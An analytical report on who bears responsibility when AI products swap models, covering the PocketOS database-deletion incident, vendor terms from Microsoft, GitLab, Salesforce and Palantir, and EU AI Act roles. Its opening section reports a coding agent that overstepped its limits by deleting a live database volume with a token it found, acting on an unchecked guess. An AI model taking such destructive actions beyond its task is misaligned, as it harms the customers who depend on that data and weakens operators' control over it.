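By the time Crane wrote, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was missing all newer data. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore days of disruption and emergency manual work. Some records of the incident leave out the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9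 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's complaint that Railway still could not say, more than 30 hours after the deletion, whether recovery was possible.

Four companies contributed to the deletion.

| Company | Contribution | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model | The model issued the delete command without checking what the volume held | No public statement that Tom's Hardware had seen |
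| Cursor, vendor of the coding product | The product let the command through, although Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions | No public statement that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Railway, infrastructure company | Its token gave access to the whole account, and its interface deleted data with no confirmation or delay | Recovered the data, introduced a 48-hour delay before deletion and promised to make token permissions clearer |
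| PocketOS, customer | It left the token where the agent could read it and had no other usable backup less than three months old | Restored the old backup, helped its clients to rebuild bookings and contacted lawyers |

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, and Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete storage, and that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make it obvious which to pick. Both are partly right. A token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from live data, and PocketOS could apparently have had one. But these ordinary tokens restrict where a program can act, not what it can do there, so PocketOS could not have created one that only managed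 domains.

At the time, Railway also gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it carried out the same command immediately when a program sent it. Railway has since applied the delay to both. The delay would have protected PocketOS whichever model sent the command, and also if a careless employee had sent it with a script.

Abdelwahab's article is also partly an advertisement. It recommends Railway's own agent and connection for outside agents, and states that because this connection offers a fixed set of tools, "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is an overstatement, since an agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use. The changes to deletion are easier to trust because customers can try them.

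Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation so far, which may not match what produced the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises readers to treat the details with caution, because some come from the chatbot.

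Part of the confession looks doubtful. The agent admits to breaking a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", but git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not apply. Crane takes the reply as proof that the agent ignored both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own. It could also mean that no instruction clearly covered this action, although another rule did tell the agent never to guess. The command itself and the token's permissions are firmer evidence, and Railway has confirmed both.

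None of this shows how much the choice of model mattered. A more cautious model might have stopped at the credential problem and asked for help, and a less capable one might never have found the token. To find out, someone would have to give several models the same task many times in a copy of PocketOS's set-up, and no one has published such a test. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

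### What the cases have in common

Neither Kumma nor PocketOS is a clear example of a model swap making a product worse. Kumma's worst conversations took place on the default model, and PocketOS was using a leading model it had chosen deliberately. In both cases, the protection around the model failed. FoloToy's safeguards let through bad answers from two different models, and at PocketOS nothing outside the model prevented a wrong guess from affecting the live database.

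In both cases, the companies also acted only after a public complaint. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report, and Railway changed its interface after Crane's post spread on social media. A customer with fewer followers might have waited longer. Both cases also came to light more easily because the failures, such as a missing database, were obvious. By contrast, an employer could use a biased ranking tool for years without anyone noticing a pattern.

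For the same reason, the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. PIRG chose questions likely to expose weaknesses, including some that a small child would be unlikely to ask. Nobody reports the swaps that went well or counts the companies that ran the same agent on the same infrastructure without losing anything. Counting entries in incident databases wouldn't solve this, because the entries depend on what victims and journalists choose to publish, and some, like the OECD's on PocketOS, record a loss that the victim later recovered.

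## How vendors divide responsibility with their customers

After the Kumma and PocketOS failures, each company could point to something another company should have done. Vendors try to settle such disputes in advance, with contracts and documentation that list the customer's duties. Many borrow the shared-responsibility model from cloud computing, where suppliers publish which duties are theirs and which are the customer's.

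### The cloud scheme and its extension to AI

When a customer rents computing power, the cloud supplier is responsible for protecting the buildings, hardware and network, and the customer is responsible for protecting whatever it runs on them. The customer's share depends on the service. On a rented machine, the customer has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. On a platform that runs the customer's programs, the supplier updates the operating system, and the customer is responsible for its own code. With finished software, such as web-based email, the supplier also maintains the program, but the customer still controls its data and decides who gets an account.

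Google Cloud promotes a variant of shared responsibility called "shared fate". Google reasons that a customer who misunderstands how responsibility is divided will have a security failure whichever side was formally responsible, so the vendor should help with the customer's part. Google offers secure default settings, ready-made configurations and access to cyber insurance, but the customer keeps its duties.

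Microsoft extends the cloud scheme to AI by dividing an application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters what goes in and out. The application layer takes the user's request, adds context and connects the model to tools. The usage layer covers what people do with the product, including accounts, acceptable-use rules and staff training. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. A customer that buys a finished Copilot product leaves most of the first two layers to Microsoft, while one that builds an application on Microsoft's hosted models takes on much of the application layer. Microsoft, which sells the finished products, advises customers to start with them because they require the least expertise.

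*Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), a proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides the work in a similar way. A customer that trains and hosts a model on rented machines is responsible for the choice of model, the training data and the filtering of prompts. If the supplier hosts the model, the supplier secures it and the two sides share the filtering. With finished software, the supplier is responsible for the model, but application security and much of the filtering fall to the "AI service user". Manral defines this user as a company that builds applications with a supplier's AI, so the term can also describe the product vendor. A customer that simply buys an application usually can't secure it. The two-party scheme is hard to apply to a product that involves a developer, a host, a vendor and a customer.

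In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compared the model developer to a car manufacturer, the company that offers a product built on the model to a dealership or rental firm, and the customer to a driver. In this comparison, the company has to follow the developer's terms, explain them to the customer and add safety features such as content filters and usage logs, while the customer is responsible for how they use the product. The comparison suits products with a fixed model or a menu of models, but not products that let customers bring their own.

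A product with a replaceable model can belong to two types of cloud service at once. If an employer connects an applicant-ranking tool to its own OpenAI account, it buys the tool as finished software and the model as a platform service. If it runs its own model on rented servers, it still buys the tool as finished software, but its duties for the model are those of a customer renting servers. Either side could supply the filter between the tool and the model. The general schemes do not assign the filter to either side, so responsibility for it depends on the product's terms.

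### Testing and support

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI agents, has a large catalogue of models. Microsoft has evaluated the models that its Azure cloud sells directly, but not the others, which include Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face. A customer that switches from a GPT model to Claude can therefore move from a model Microsoft has evaluated to one it hasn't, within the same catalogue. Whether Microsoft has evaluated a model depends on how it sells the model, which is weak evidence of how risky the model is. Microsoft recommends that customers run their own safety tests on all models.

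Customers can also connect Foundry agents to models outside the catalogue. Microsoft's *Bring your own model to Foundry Agent Service* says they do this at their own risk. They must supply safeguards such as a system prompt and content filters, and check whether data will leave the region or legal regime it needs to stay in. When Microsoft released the feature in April 2026, its employee budzynski added in *Bring Your Own Model to Foundry Agent Service Is Now Generally Available* (2026) that customers must comply with the model's licence.

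GitLab also leaves vetting to customers who bring their own model, as its *Agentic AI, enterprise control* (2026) confirms, but it gives them some help in choosing one. *Models and hardware requirements* rates each supported model for each feature. GPT-4o, for example, has full functionality for code completion but limited functionality for the agent platform, and GitLab doesn't support using a model for a feature on which it is rated "limited". The ratings cover whether a feature works well with a model, but not what the model refuses or how easily an attacker can manipulate it.

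GitLab also lets customers try "compatible" models from outside the supported list, as long as the models use the same interface format as OpenAI's. This option is in beta, and GitLab gives no technical support for problems specific to the chosen model.

Palantir, which sells software for analysing an organisation's data, goes further by withholding some features from customers' own models. Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP* recommends using such a model only if legal or compliance rules prevent the use of Palantir's, or if the customer has a fine-tuned or otherwise unusual model. Customers can use their own model in the chatbots and workflows they build themselves, but not in AIP Assist, Palantir's built-in assistant, or in two features that generate and explain data pipelines. Palantir designed these features around its tests of the models it provides, and "cannot guarantee that they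 work" with others. It has no plans to lift the restriction.

The restriction is inconvenient, but it is a more useful warning than a general disclaimer because it shows which features depended on the vendor's tests. It protects only those features. If a customer builds an applicant-ranking workflow in Palantir's software and connects its own model, testing is up to the customer.

These terms leave the most testing to organisations with strict obligations. GitLab markets its self-hosted product to banks, governments and operators of critical infrastructure that can't send data to outside AI companies. GitLab points out that many of them have their own procedures for approving models, and some may test more thoroughly than a software vendor would. But a small public body may have the same data restrictions and no one qualified to test a model.

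### Filters and data controls

Microsoft applies its guardrails to the text models that Azure sells directly. Customers can set controls for an agent at four points: the user's input, the request the model sends to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool controls are still in preview.

By default, an agent uses the guardrail attached to its model. If the customer moves the agent to a model with a weaker guardrail, the agent becomes less protected, even though nobody has edited its settings. To prevent this, the customer can assign a guardrail to the agent itself, which replaces the model's guardrail entirely. But if this guardrail leaves out the tool controls, Microsoft's filters will not check what the agent sends to its tools.

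Microsoft's guide also describes the filter settings backwards. It calls "Low" the least restrictive level and "High" the most restrictive, but "Low" flags all harmful content from low severity upwards, while "High" flags only the most severe. A customer that relied on these descriptions could choose the weakest filter thinking it was the strongest.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, keeps its protections in place when customers bring their own model. Customers connect the model through their own account with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. According to Salesforce's *Supported Models*, each request still passes through Salesforce's interface, and all features of its Trust Layer remain available. These features mask sensitive data such as social security numbers, check outputs for toxic language and keep an audit trail. A vendor can therefore let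 customers choose their own models and still apply its filters, at least while requests pass through its servers. GitLab could not do the same for a customer whose prompts never leave the customer's network, though it could supply filters for the customer to run.

While data masking is on, the Trust Layer limits every model to 65,536 tokens at a time, and Salesforce says customers can turn masking off to use a model's full capacity. A customer that switches models to process very long documents therefore has a reason to remove a safeguard. In *Trust Layer*, Salesforce also promises that outside model companies will retain no data, but this depends on its agreements with them. A customer that uses its own account with a model company should check whether its own agreement includes the same term.

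Palantir gives customers considerable control over which data a model can receive, which administrators restrict with labels called markings. An organisation can set one policy for all its models, but a policy for a specific model replaces the general one completely. An administrator who sets a new model to accept any data therefore overrides the organisation's restrictions for that model. Palantir's *Models backed by compute modules* explains that customers can also place a program between Palantir and the model to insert extra prompts or remove data. Users pick the resulting model from the same list as Palantir's own models, and may be unable to tell that the customer has changed the instructions, even if the underlying model is a familiar one.

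### Indemnities and limits on liability

GitLab's *AI Functionality Terms* include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or damages. GitLab pays to defend customers against certain claims over output from the models it supplies. Judging by its exceptions, the indemnity mainly covers intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the assistant reproduced another company's code. It does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with other materials. Programmers routinely edit suggested code and insert it into existing programs, so the indemnity would have little effect if these exceptions were read strictly.

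If the customer supplies the model, GitLab accepts no liability for the model, its output or the agent's actions. Where the law does not allow this exclusion, the terms limit GitLab's liability to $1,000.

The exclusion depends on whose model the customer used, even if the model was not at fault. If GitLab's software gave an agent the wrong file path and the agent deleted a customer's project, the ordinary contract would decide what GitLab owed if GitLab had supplied the model. The exclusion would appear to apply if the agent ran on the customer's model, although the error was GitLab's. The exclusion was narrower in GitLab's *AI Functionality Terms V3*, which GitLab retired in March 2025 and which excluded output "generated by" the customer's models. The current terms exclude output and actions of GitLab's own features whenever a customer's model powers them.

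The wording may also leave a gap for models that GitLab calls "compatible". GitLab's documentation states that these do not count as customer models under the terms, and they aren't GitLab's models either if the customer hosts them. Read literally, the terms apply neither the indemnity nor the exclusion to these models, which GitLab supports least, so the main contract governs instead. GitLab probably did not intend to accept more liability for untested models than for supported ones. The documentation still uses a name for customer models that the current terms have dropped, so it may not have been updated to match them.

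Microsoft's indemnity, a promise to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims over AI output, depends on the customer's safeguards as well as the model. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers that build on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, to include a system prompt instructing the model to avoid copyright infringement. They must also test whether their product reproduces other people's material and keep the results. For uses such as open-ended writing or code generation, they must switch on filters against jailbreaks and copied text or code. When a claim arrives, the customer has to prove that it met these requirements.

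The conditions require a test of the customer's product but don't mention retesting after a change of model. If a customer's test report covers one GPT model and a claim arises over output from its successor, the customer might have trouble proving that it complied. Repeating the test with each new model would be an easy precaution.

A customer that brings in an outside model can lose the protection. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), customers who do this in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lose it unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and they meet the conditions there. SAMexpert also found that Microsoft removed the reference to this protection from Copilot Studio's product terms in June 2026 without announcing the change. The protection continued under a separate document, but a buyer who read only the product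 terms would not have known that it existed or how to keep it.

Even in full, Microsoft's promise is about intellectual property. It would do nothing for an employer whose ranking tool discriminated against women.

### Changes the customer did not choose

Customers take on most of these duties when they choose a model, but vendors also replace models themselves. Under GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan*, the company updates its documentation but doesn't notify customers when it switches to another model from an existing supplier, as long as the processing of data doesn't change materially in other ways. Switching to a new supplier triggers a separate procedure. This distinction makes sense for data protection, which depends mainly on which company receives the data, but it is a poor test for changes in behaviour, because two model versions from the same developer can differ in how often they guess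 or stray from a task.

Salesforce gives more warning. It announces model retirements in its monthly release notes, usually with a shutdown date, and tells customers to test each part of their application with the recommended replacement. After that date, it redirects requests for the retired model to another one. For example, requests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet now go to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests for GPT-4 go to GPT-4o. The application keeps running, which most customers will want, but a customer that missed the announcement may not know that its application now depends on a model it never tested. GitLab instead lets a feature stop working when the customer's selected model is removed, which is more disruptive but much harder to overlook.

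UiPath's office automation software may switch to one of UiPath's own models if the customer's model becomes unreachable. To prevent this, UiPath recommends a policy that blocks its models, so that the call fails and the attempt appears in the audit log. A company that brought its own model for legal reasons would need this policy in place before an outage.

### The model developer's own rules

Model developers publish usage policies that forbid certain uses and require safeguards for others. Even when customers can choose the model, the vendor usually holds the account, so the developer deals with the vendor. OpenAI's customer, for instance, was FoloToy rather than the parents who bought its toy bear, so OpenAI suspended FoloToy. ISACA advises vendors to pass these rules on in language their customers can understand.

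A customer that brings its own API key has to follow the developer's policy itself, and the developer can suspend the customer directly. The vendor might learn of a violation only when the product stops working. A customer that downloads an open-weight model has no account with the developer, but the licence can restrict how the customer uses the model.

Some developers keep rights against customers even when another company sells the model. Microsoft's terms for Foundry allow xAI to enforce its acceptable-use policy directly against customers who use its Grok models. Meta has a similar right for the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models that Azure sells. Meta's terms also withhold permission from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the preceding calendar month. That limit affects few customers, but the enforcement rights affect many more, because a customer that has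 paid only Microsoft can still face a complaint from xAI or Meta.

Foundry customers also have to follow Microsoft's rules. SAMexpert reports that since June 2026 Microsoft's code of conduct has applied to every model in Foundry, including those Microsoft has not evaluated, and that Microsoft can suspend customers who break it. In the same update, Microsoft moved several model developers' terms from its product terms to online documentation. It can now change those terms without including them in its monthly list of contract changes, so customers have to check the documentation themselves.

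Palantir requires an administrator to accept the terms of each new family of models before anyone can use it, according to its *Enable AIP features*. This makes a change in terms easier to notice. The administrator may not read the terms closely, but someone has to approve the change, and the customer can find out who did.

### Who holds each duty

The table shows how documents from Microsoft, GitLab, Salesforce and UiPath assign six duties. "Unassigned" means that none of these documents gives the duty to anyone.

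| Duty | Model menu | Bring your own key | Bring your own model | Change by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test what the model refuses | Microsoft: vendor, for models it sells directly; customer, for all models | Microsoft: customer | Microsoft and GitLab: customer | Salesforce: customer, after an announced retirement. Unassigned if there is no announcement |
| Test resistance to hidden instructions | Microsoft: customer, with the vendor's testing tools | Microsoft: customer, under a general duty to add safeguards | Microsoft: customer, under the same general duty | Salesforce: customer, as part of general testing. Unassigned if there is no announcement |
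| Filter outputs | Microsoft: vendor supplies the filter, customer can adjust it | Microsoft: customer. Salesforce: vendor | Microsoft: customer | Salesforce: vendor |
| Set tool permissions | Microsoft: customer | Microsoft: customer | Microsoft: customer | Unassigned |
| Keep logs | Salesforce: vendor | Salesforce and UiPath: vendor | UiPath: vendor | Salesforce: vendor |
| Give notice of incidents | GitLab: host, to the vendor, for security breaches. Notice to the customer unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned | GitLab: host, to the vendor, for security breaches. Notice to the customer unassigned |

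The last row has the most gaps. GitLab requires hosts to have procedures for reporting breaches, but only for models on its own menu. Data-protection contracts often require notice when personal data leaks, but a model can start ranking women lower without any leak. A vendor that learned of the problem from one customer might therefore have no contractual duty to warn the others.

The permissions entry in the last column is less obvious. The customer chose the permissions with the old model in mind, but none of these documents tells anyone to review them after the vendor replaces that model.

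An audit trail is not always a full record. When customers run their own GitLab installation but use a GitLab-supplied model, GitLab's servers create no detailed logs, even if the customer has switched on AI logging. GitLab does this to avoid leaks of sensitive information. These customers get a better indemnity than they would with their own model, but may have less evidence of what the model did.

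### Where the cloud comparison fails

The maker of an operating system normally publishes a patch when a flaw is found, and customers can install and check it. A customer that discovers a bias in its AI model usually has no such patch. It can change the prompt, add a filter or fine-tune the model again, but each of these may alter other behaviour, and if the model is closed, the customer can't examine the weights to see what went wrong. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent "inherits the limitations" of its model and advises customers to evaluate the model before choosing it, which may reveal a bad disposition but does not remove it.

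Cloud customers don't write their own patches either; they rely on the maker of the operating system. A closer parallel would be requiring the model developer to correct harmful behaviour that customers report, but none of the vendors' documents described above contains such a requirement. GitLab comes nearest by requiring hosts on its own menu to have a process for reporting and resolving bugs.

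Contracts may even discourage customers from looking for the cause. GitLab's terms forbid customers to "discover" the safety features or operation of a model, whether it is GitLab's or the customer's own. The clause is probably meant to stop customers from copying a developer's technology. But read literally, it would also stop a customer from studying how its own fine-tuned model works, even though GitLab makes the customer responsible for evaluating that model's risks.

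The cloud scheme also works best between companies that have agreed to it. Microsoft states that it has no responsibility "to you or others" for outside services that a customer connects to an agent. A rejected job applicant never accepted that term, and a contract between two companies cannot by itself take away her legal claims. Microsoft also advises Foundry customers to avoid uses that affect people's access to employment. That warning may help Microsoft in a dispute with the employer, but the applicant never received it. Contracts can give rights to outsiders, as xAI's and Meta's rights against Foundry customers show. Vendors could give similar rights to people harmed by their products, but they have little commercial reason to.

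Vendors can reasonably reply that the customer chose the model and is often the only party that knows what the product is for. A company that sells a general tool for building agents can't test every model against every use, and GitLab does not learn which model a self-hosted customer runs. If vendors were accountable for models they had never seen, many would stop accepting them, and organisations that cannot send their data to an outside AI company might have to do without the product.

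This reply is strongest for a general platform that the customer sets up itself. It is weaker for a specialised product such as the applicant-ranking tool, because the vendor knows what the tool is for, wrote the system prompt and has the bias tests used on the original model. The vendor could give customers those tests to run on any replacement, without seeing their data or guaranteeing the result. The reply fails when GitLab moves its customers to another model from the same supplier, because GitLab chose the model and the customers may not know it has changed.

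## Who counts as provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

A vendor's terms bind only the companies that accept them, but the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) imposes legal duties on companies that sell or use AI in the EU, and on some outside it if people in the EU use the output. In July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the Act, changing some of the rules on who owes which duties to whom and postponing many other rules.

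The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is the working product, which infers predictions, text, recommendations or decisions from its input. A hiring tool built on GPT-6 Astra therefore has a model provider (OpenAI), a system provider (normally the vendor) and a deployer (the employer).

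### The roles and their duties

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. An organisation that builds a system for its own use under its own name is also a provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If FoloToy sold its Kumma bear in the EU, a parent who switched it from GPT-4o to Mistral Large for personal use would not be a deployer. FoloToy would be the system's provider with either model.

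Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or systems used for purposes that the Act lists because they can seriously affect people's lives. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of the second kind. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, document it and assess whether it complies with the Act. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight, and some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

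A serious incident can be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could count as one if a tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The high-risk rules would require the vendor to tell the authorities, though not necessarily its other customers.

### What a model provider must disclose

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems.

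The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of that information, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and the origin of the training data. It omits refusal rates, hallucination rates, measures of bias and resistance to hijacking. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, so the Commission could insist on more. But a vendor comparing two models might receive complete documentation for both and still not know which one hallucinates more often.

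Article 53 entitles system providers to documentation about the model. A customer that connects a model through its own account is usually a deployer, so it doesn't have this right. The vendor does, but may not know which model the customer has picked. The customer may therefore have to choose between models without the documentation.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that a licence lacking any of these rights does not qualify, although the Commission tolerates some restrictions for safety. Meta's Llama licence may not qualify because it excludes the largest companies.

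According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so a customer that switches to it from a newer model may get less documentation.

### When someone else becomes the system provider

Article 25 transfers the system provider's role to another company in three situations. One of them, substantial modification of a high-risk system, has its own legal test. The other two don't depend on the model. The text below follows the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments.

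A company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the system's provider under Article 25(1)(a). An employer that relabelled a purchased ranking tool as its own would become the provider even if it kept the vendor's model. The employer and the vendor can divide the obligations differently by contract.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a company can become a provider by changing an AI system's purpose. If an employer buys a general office assistant that is not a high-risk system and sets it up to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes it high-risk and the employer becomes the provider.

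Whether the assistant was already high-risk depends largely on how its vendor described it. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines, which the law firm Slaughter and May has summarised. If a vendor presents a product as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. The vendor would then already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer would be only a deployer. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose marketing promotes that use.

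When the role passes to a new provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets, and it does not have to provide this help if it "clearly specified" that its system was not to become a high-risk one.

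A clear exclusion therefore benefits the vendor by making the employer the provider and releasing the vendor from the duty to help the employer. This is arguably reasonable, because a company that ruled out a use should not have to prepare the paperwork for it. But the employer would have all the duties of a provider and no right to see the vendor's tests or system prompt, so it could hardly show that the system complies. In most cases it would have to buy a product made for hiring instead.

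Microsoft advises Foundry customers to avoid uses that affect access to employment, but this advice may not be clear enough to release the company from the duty to help. The vendor of a dedicated ranking tool can't be released this way, because its tool is already high-risk and it therefore can't specify that the tool must not become so.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

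Article 25(4) requires an agreement between the vendor and the model's developer, which fits badly with models that anyone can download. A vendor that built a ranking tool on an open-weight model would need an agreement with a developer that may never have heard of it, even though Article 53 might excuse that developer from giving the vendor any documentation. The requirement also fits badly with bring-your-own-key products, because the customer has the contract with the developer.

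The 2026 amendment made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fine for this category as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Choosing a model and modifying one

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a customer that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

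Fine-tuning on hiring records would fall far below the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and an employer fine-tuned it in three passes over 50,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each. At a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the developer would have used about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations and the employer about 5.4 × 10¹⁹, or 0.003% of the original. To pass the threshold, the employer would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens.

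Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a customer may be unable to calculate this percentage. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives absolute figures of one third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and one third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The employer in the example would use about 1/600 of the lower figure.

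A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

Choosing another model involves no training, so it can't make a customer the provider of that model. A customer could switch from a model that refuses dangerous requests to one that answers them without coming any closer to the training threshold for becoming a provider. That threshold determines who documents a model, but it is a poor guide to how much a product's behaviour has changed, since even fine-tuning far below it can introduce a bias.

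Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the documentation after a small modification. The firm infers that the duty stays with the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider what it changed. Orrick advises developers to demand this information by contract. This works for a commercial model, but an open-source model could lose its exemption if the terms restrict use too much.

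The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. An employer that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to rank applicants could therefore be a model provider, even if it never sells the model.

### Roles in the four kinds of swap

The table gives the most likely roles when a business uses the product and nobody rebrands it, changes its purpose or substantially modifies it.

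| Arrangement | Model provider | System provider | Deployer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model menu | Developer of the chosen model | Vendor | Customer | The vendor needs information on every model it lists |
| Bring your own key | Developer of the chosen model | Vendor | Customer | The vendor may have no contract with the developer |
| Bring your own model | Original developer, unless the customer trained the model itself or exceeded the threshold | Vendor | Customer | The vendor may not know which model is in use |
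| Change by the vendor | Developer of the new model | Vendor | Customer | The customer may not know that the model has changed |

Hosting someone else's model does not by itself make a company the provider of the model or of the product. If a host also supplies the model to the maker of a high-risk system, it may need a written agreement under Article 25(4).

The entries for bring your own key and bring your own model assume that the vendor sells an AI system. Some products are sold without a model, so they can't make the inferences from input that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. One could argue that the customer creates the system by connecting a model and then puts it into service for its own use, which would make the customer the provider from the start. The counterargument is that the vendor designs the product, sets its purpose and sells it under its own name, while the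 customer adds one component. The argument that the customer is the provider is stronger for a bare toolkit than for a finished hiring tool with its own purpose and system prompt.

Swapping the model can also change which authority supervises the product. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose model and application come from the same company or group. Since GitHub belongs to Microsoft, the rule, read literally, puts GitHub Copilot under the AI Office when it runs on a Microsoft model and under national authorities when it runs on Claude. The amendment doesn't specify how to treat a product that offers both kinds of model. Business customers that only use the product stay under national supervision whichever model it runs on.

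### The applicant-ranking tool

The tool in the hypothetical hiring case is high-risk whether it runs the vendor's model A or model B, which the employer fine-tuned. At first, the vendor is the system provider and the employer is the deployer. B's original developer is the model provider and remains so, because the employer's fine-tuning is too small to change that.

The employer has not put its own name on the tool. It also hasn't changed the tool's purpose, since the vendor sold it to rank applicants. Unless the swap is a substantial modification, the vendor remains the provider, even though it has never seen the new model.

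The employer's access to evidence also depends on whether it counts as a deployer or a provider. As a deployer, it receives instructions for use but has no right under Article 25(2) to the vendor's technical documentation or to technical access. If it became the provider, the vendor would have to supply both, probably including the bias tests on model A. So the employer can claim the help it needs to investigate model B only if it takes on the provider's duties.

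It could still test B by itself. Testing for bias against ethnic minorities, for example, may require sensitive personal data. The amended Act allows deployers to process such data under strict conditions when they can't detect the bias any other way, but this provision explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority and ask for an explanation of the decision, according to Eduverse. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through that authority, which can request it from the vendor or the employer. That could help establish what happened, but other laws govern compensation.

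### What applies now

Most of these rules have not taken effect. The main dates come from the amending regulation, the Commission's guidance and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which the Parliament updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that take effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; most transparency duties for AI systems |
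| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August; new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models marketed before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk systems with listed purposes, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Most duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

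Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act and does not apply until December 2027. Until then, an employer that rebrands a ranking tool does not become its provider under Article 25, and the vendor does not owe the employer documents. The EU delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

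A vendor can also delay compliance by putting a system on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, because the rules will then cover it only once its design changes significantly. The final amendment ties this exemption to the rules' new start dates, although the law firm Slaughter and May had warned in May that it would cover only systems marketed before August 2026. A ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting the high-risk rules until its design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

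### Swaps in products that are not high-risk

Ordinary coding and office assistants are usually not high-risk. Their providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI and add machine-readable marks to generated content (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026). Providers and deployers must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

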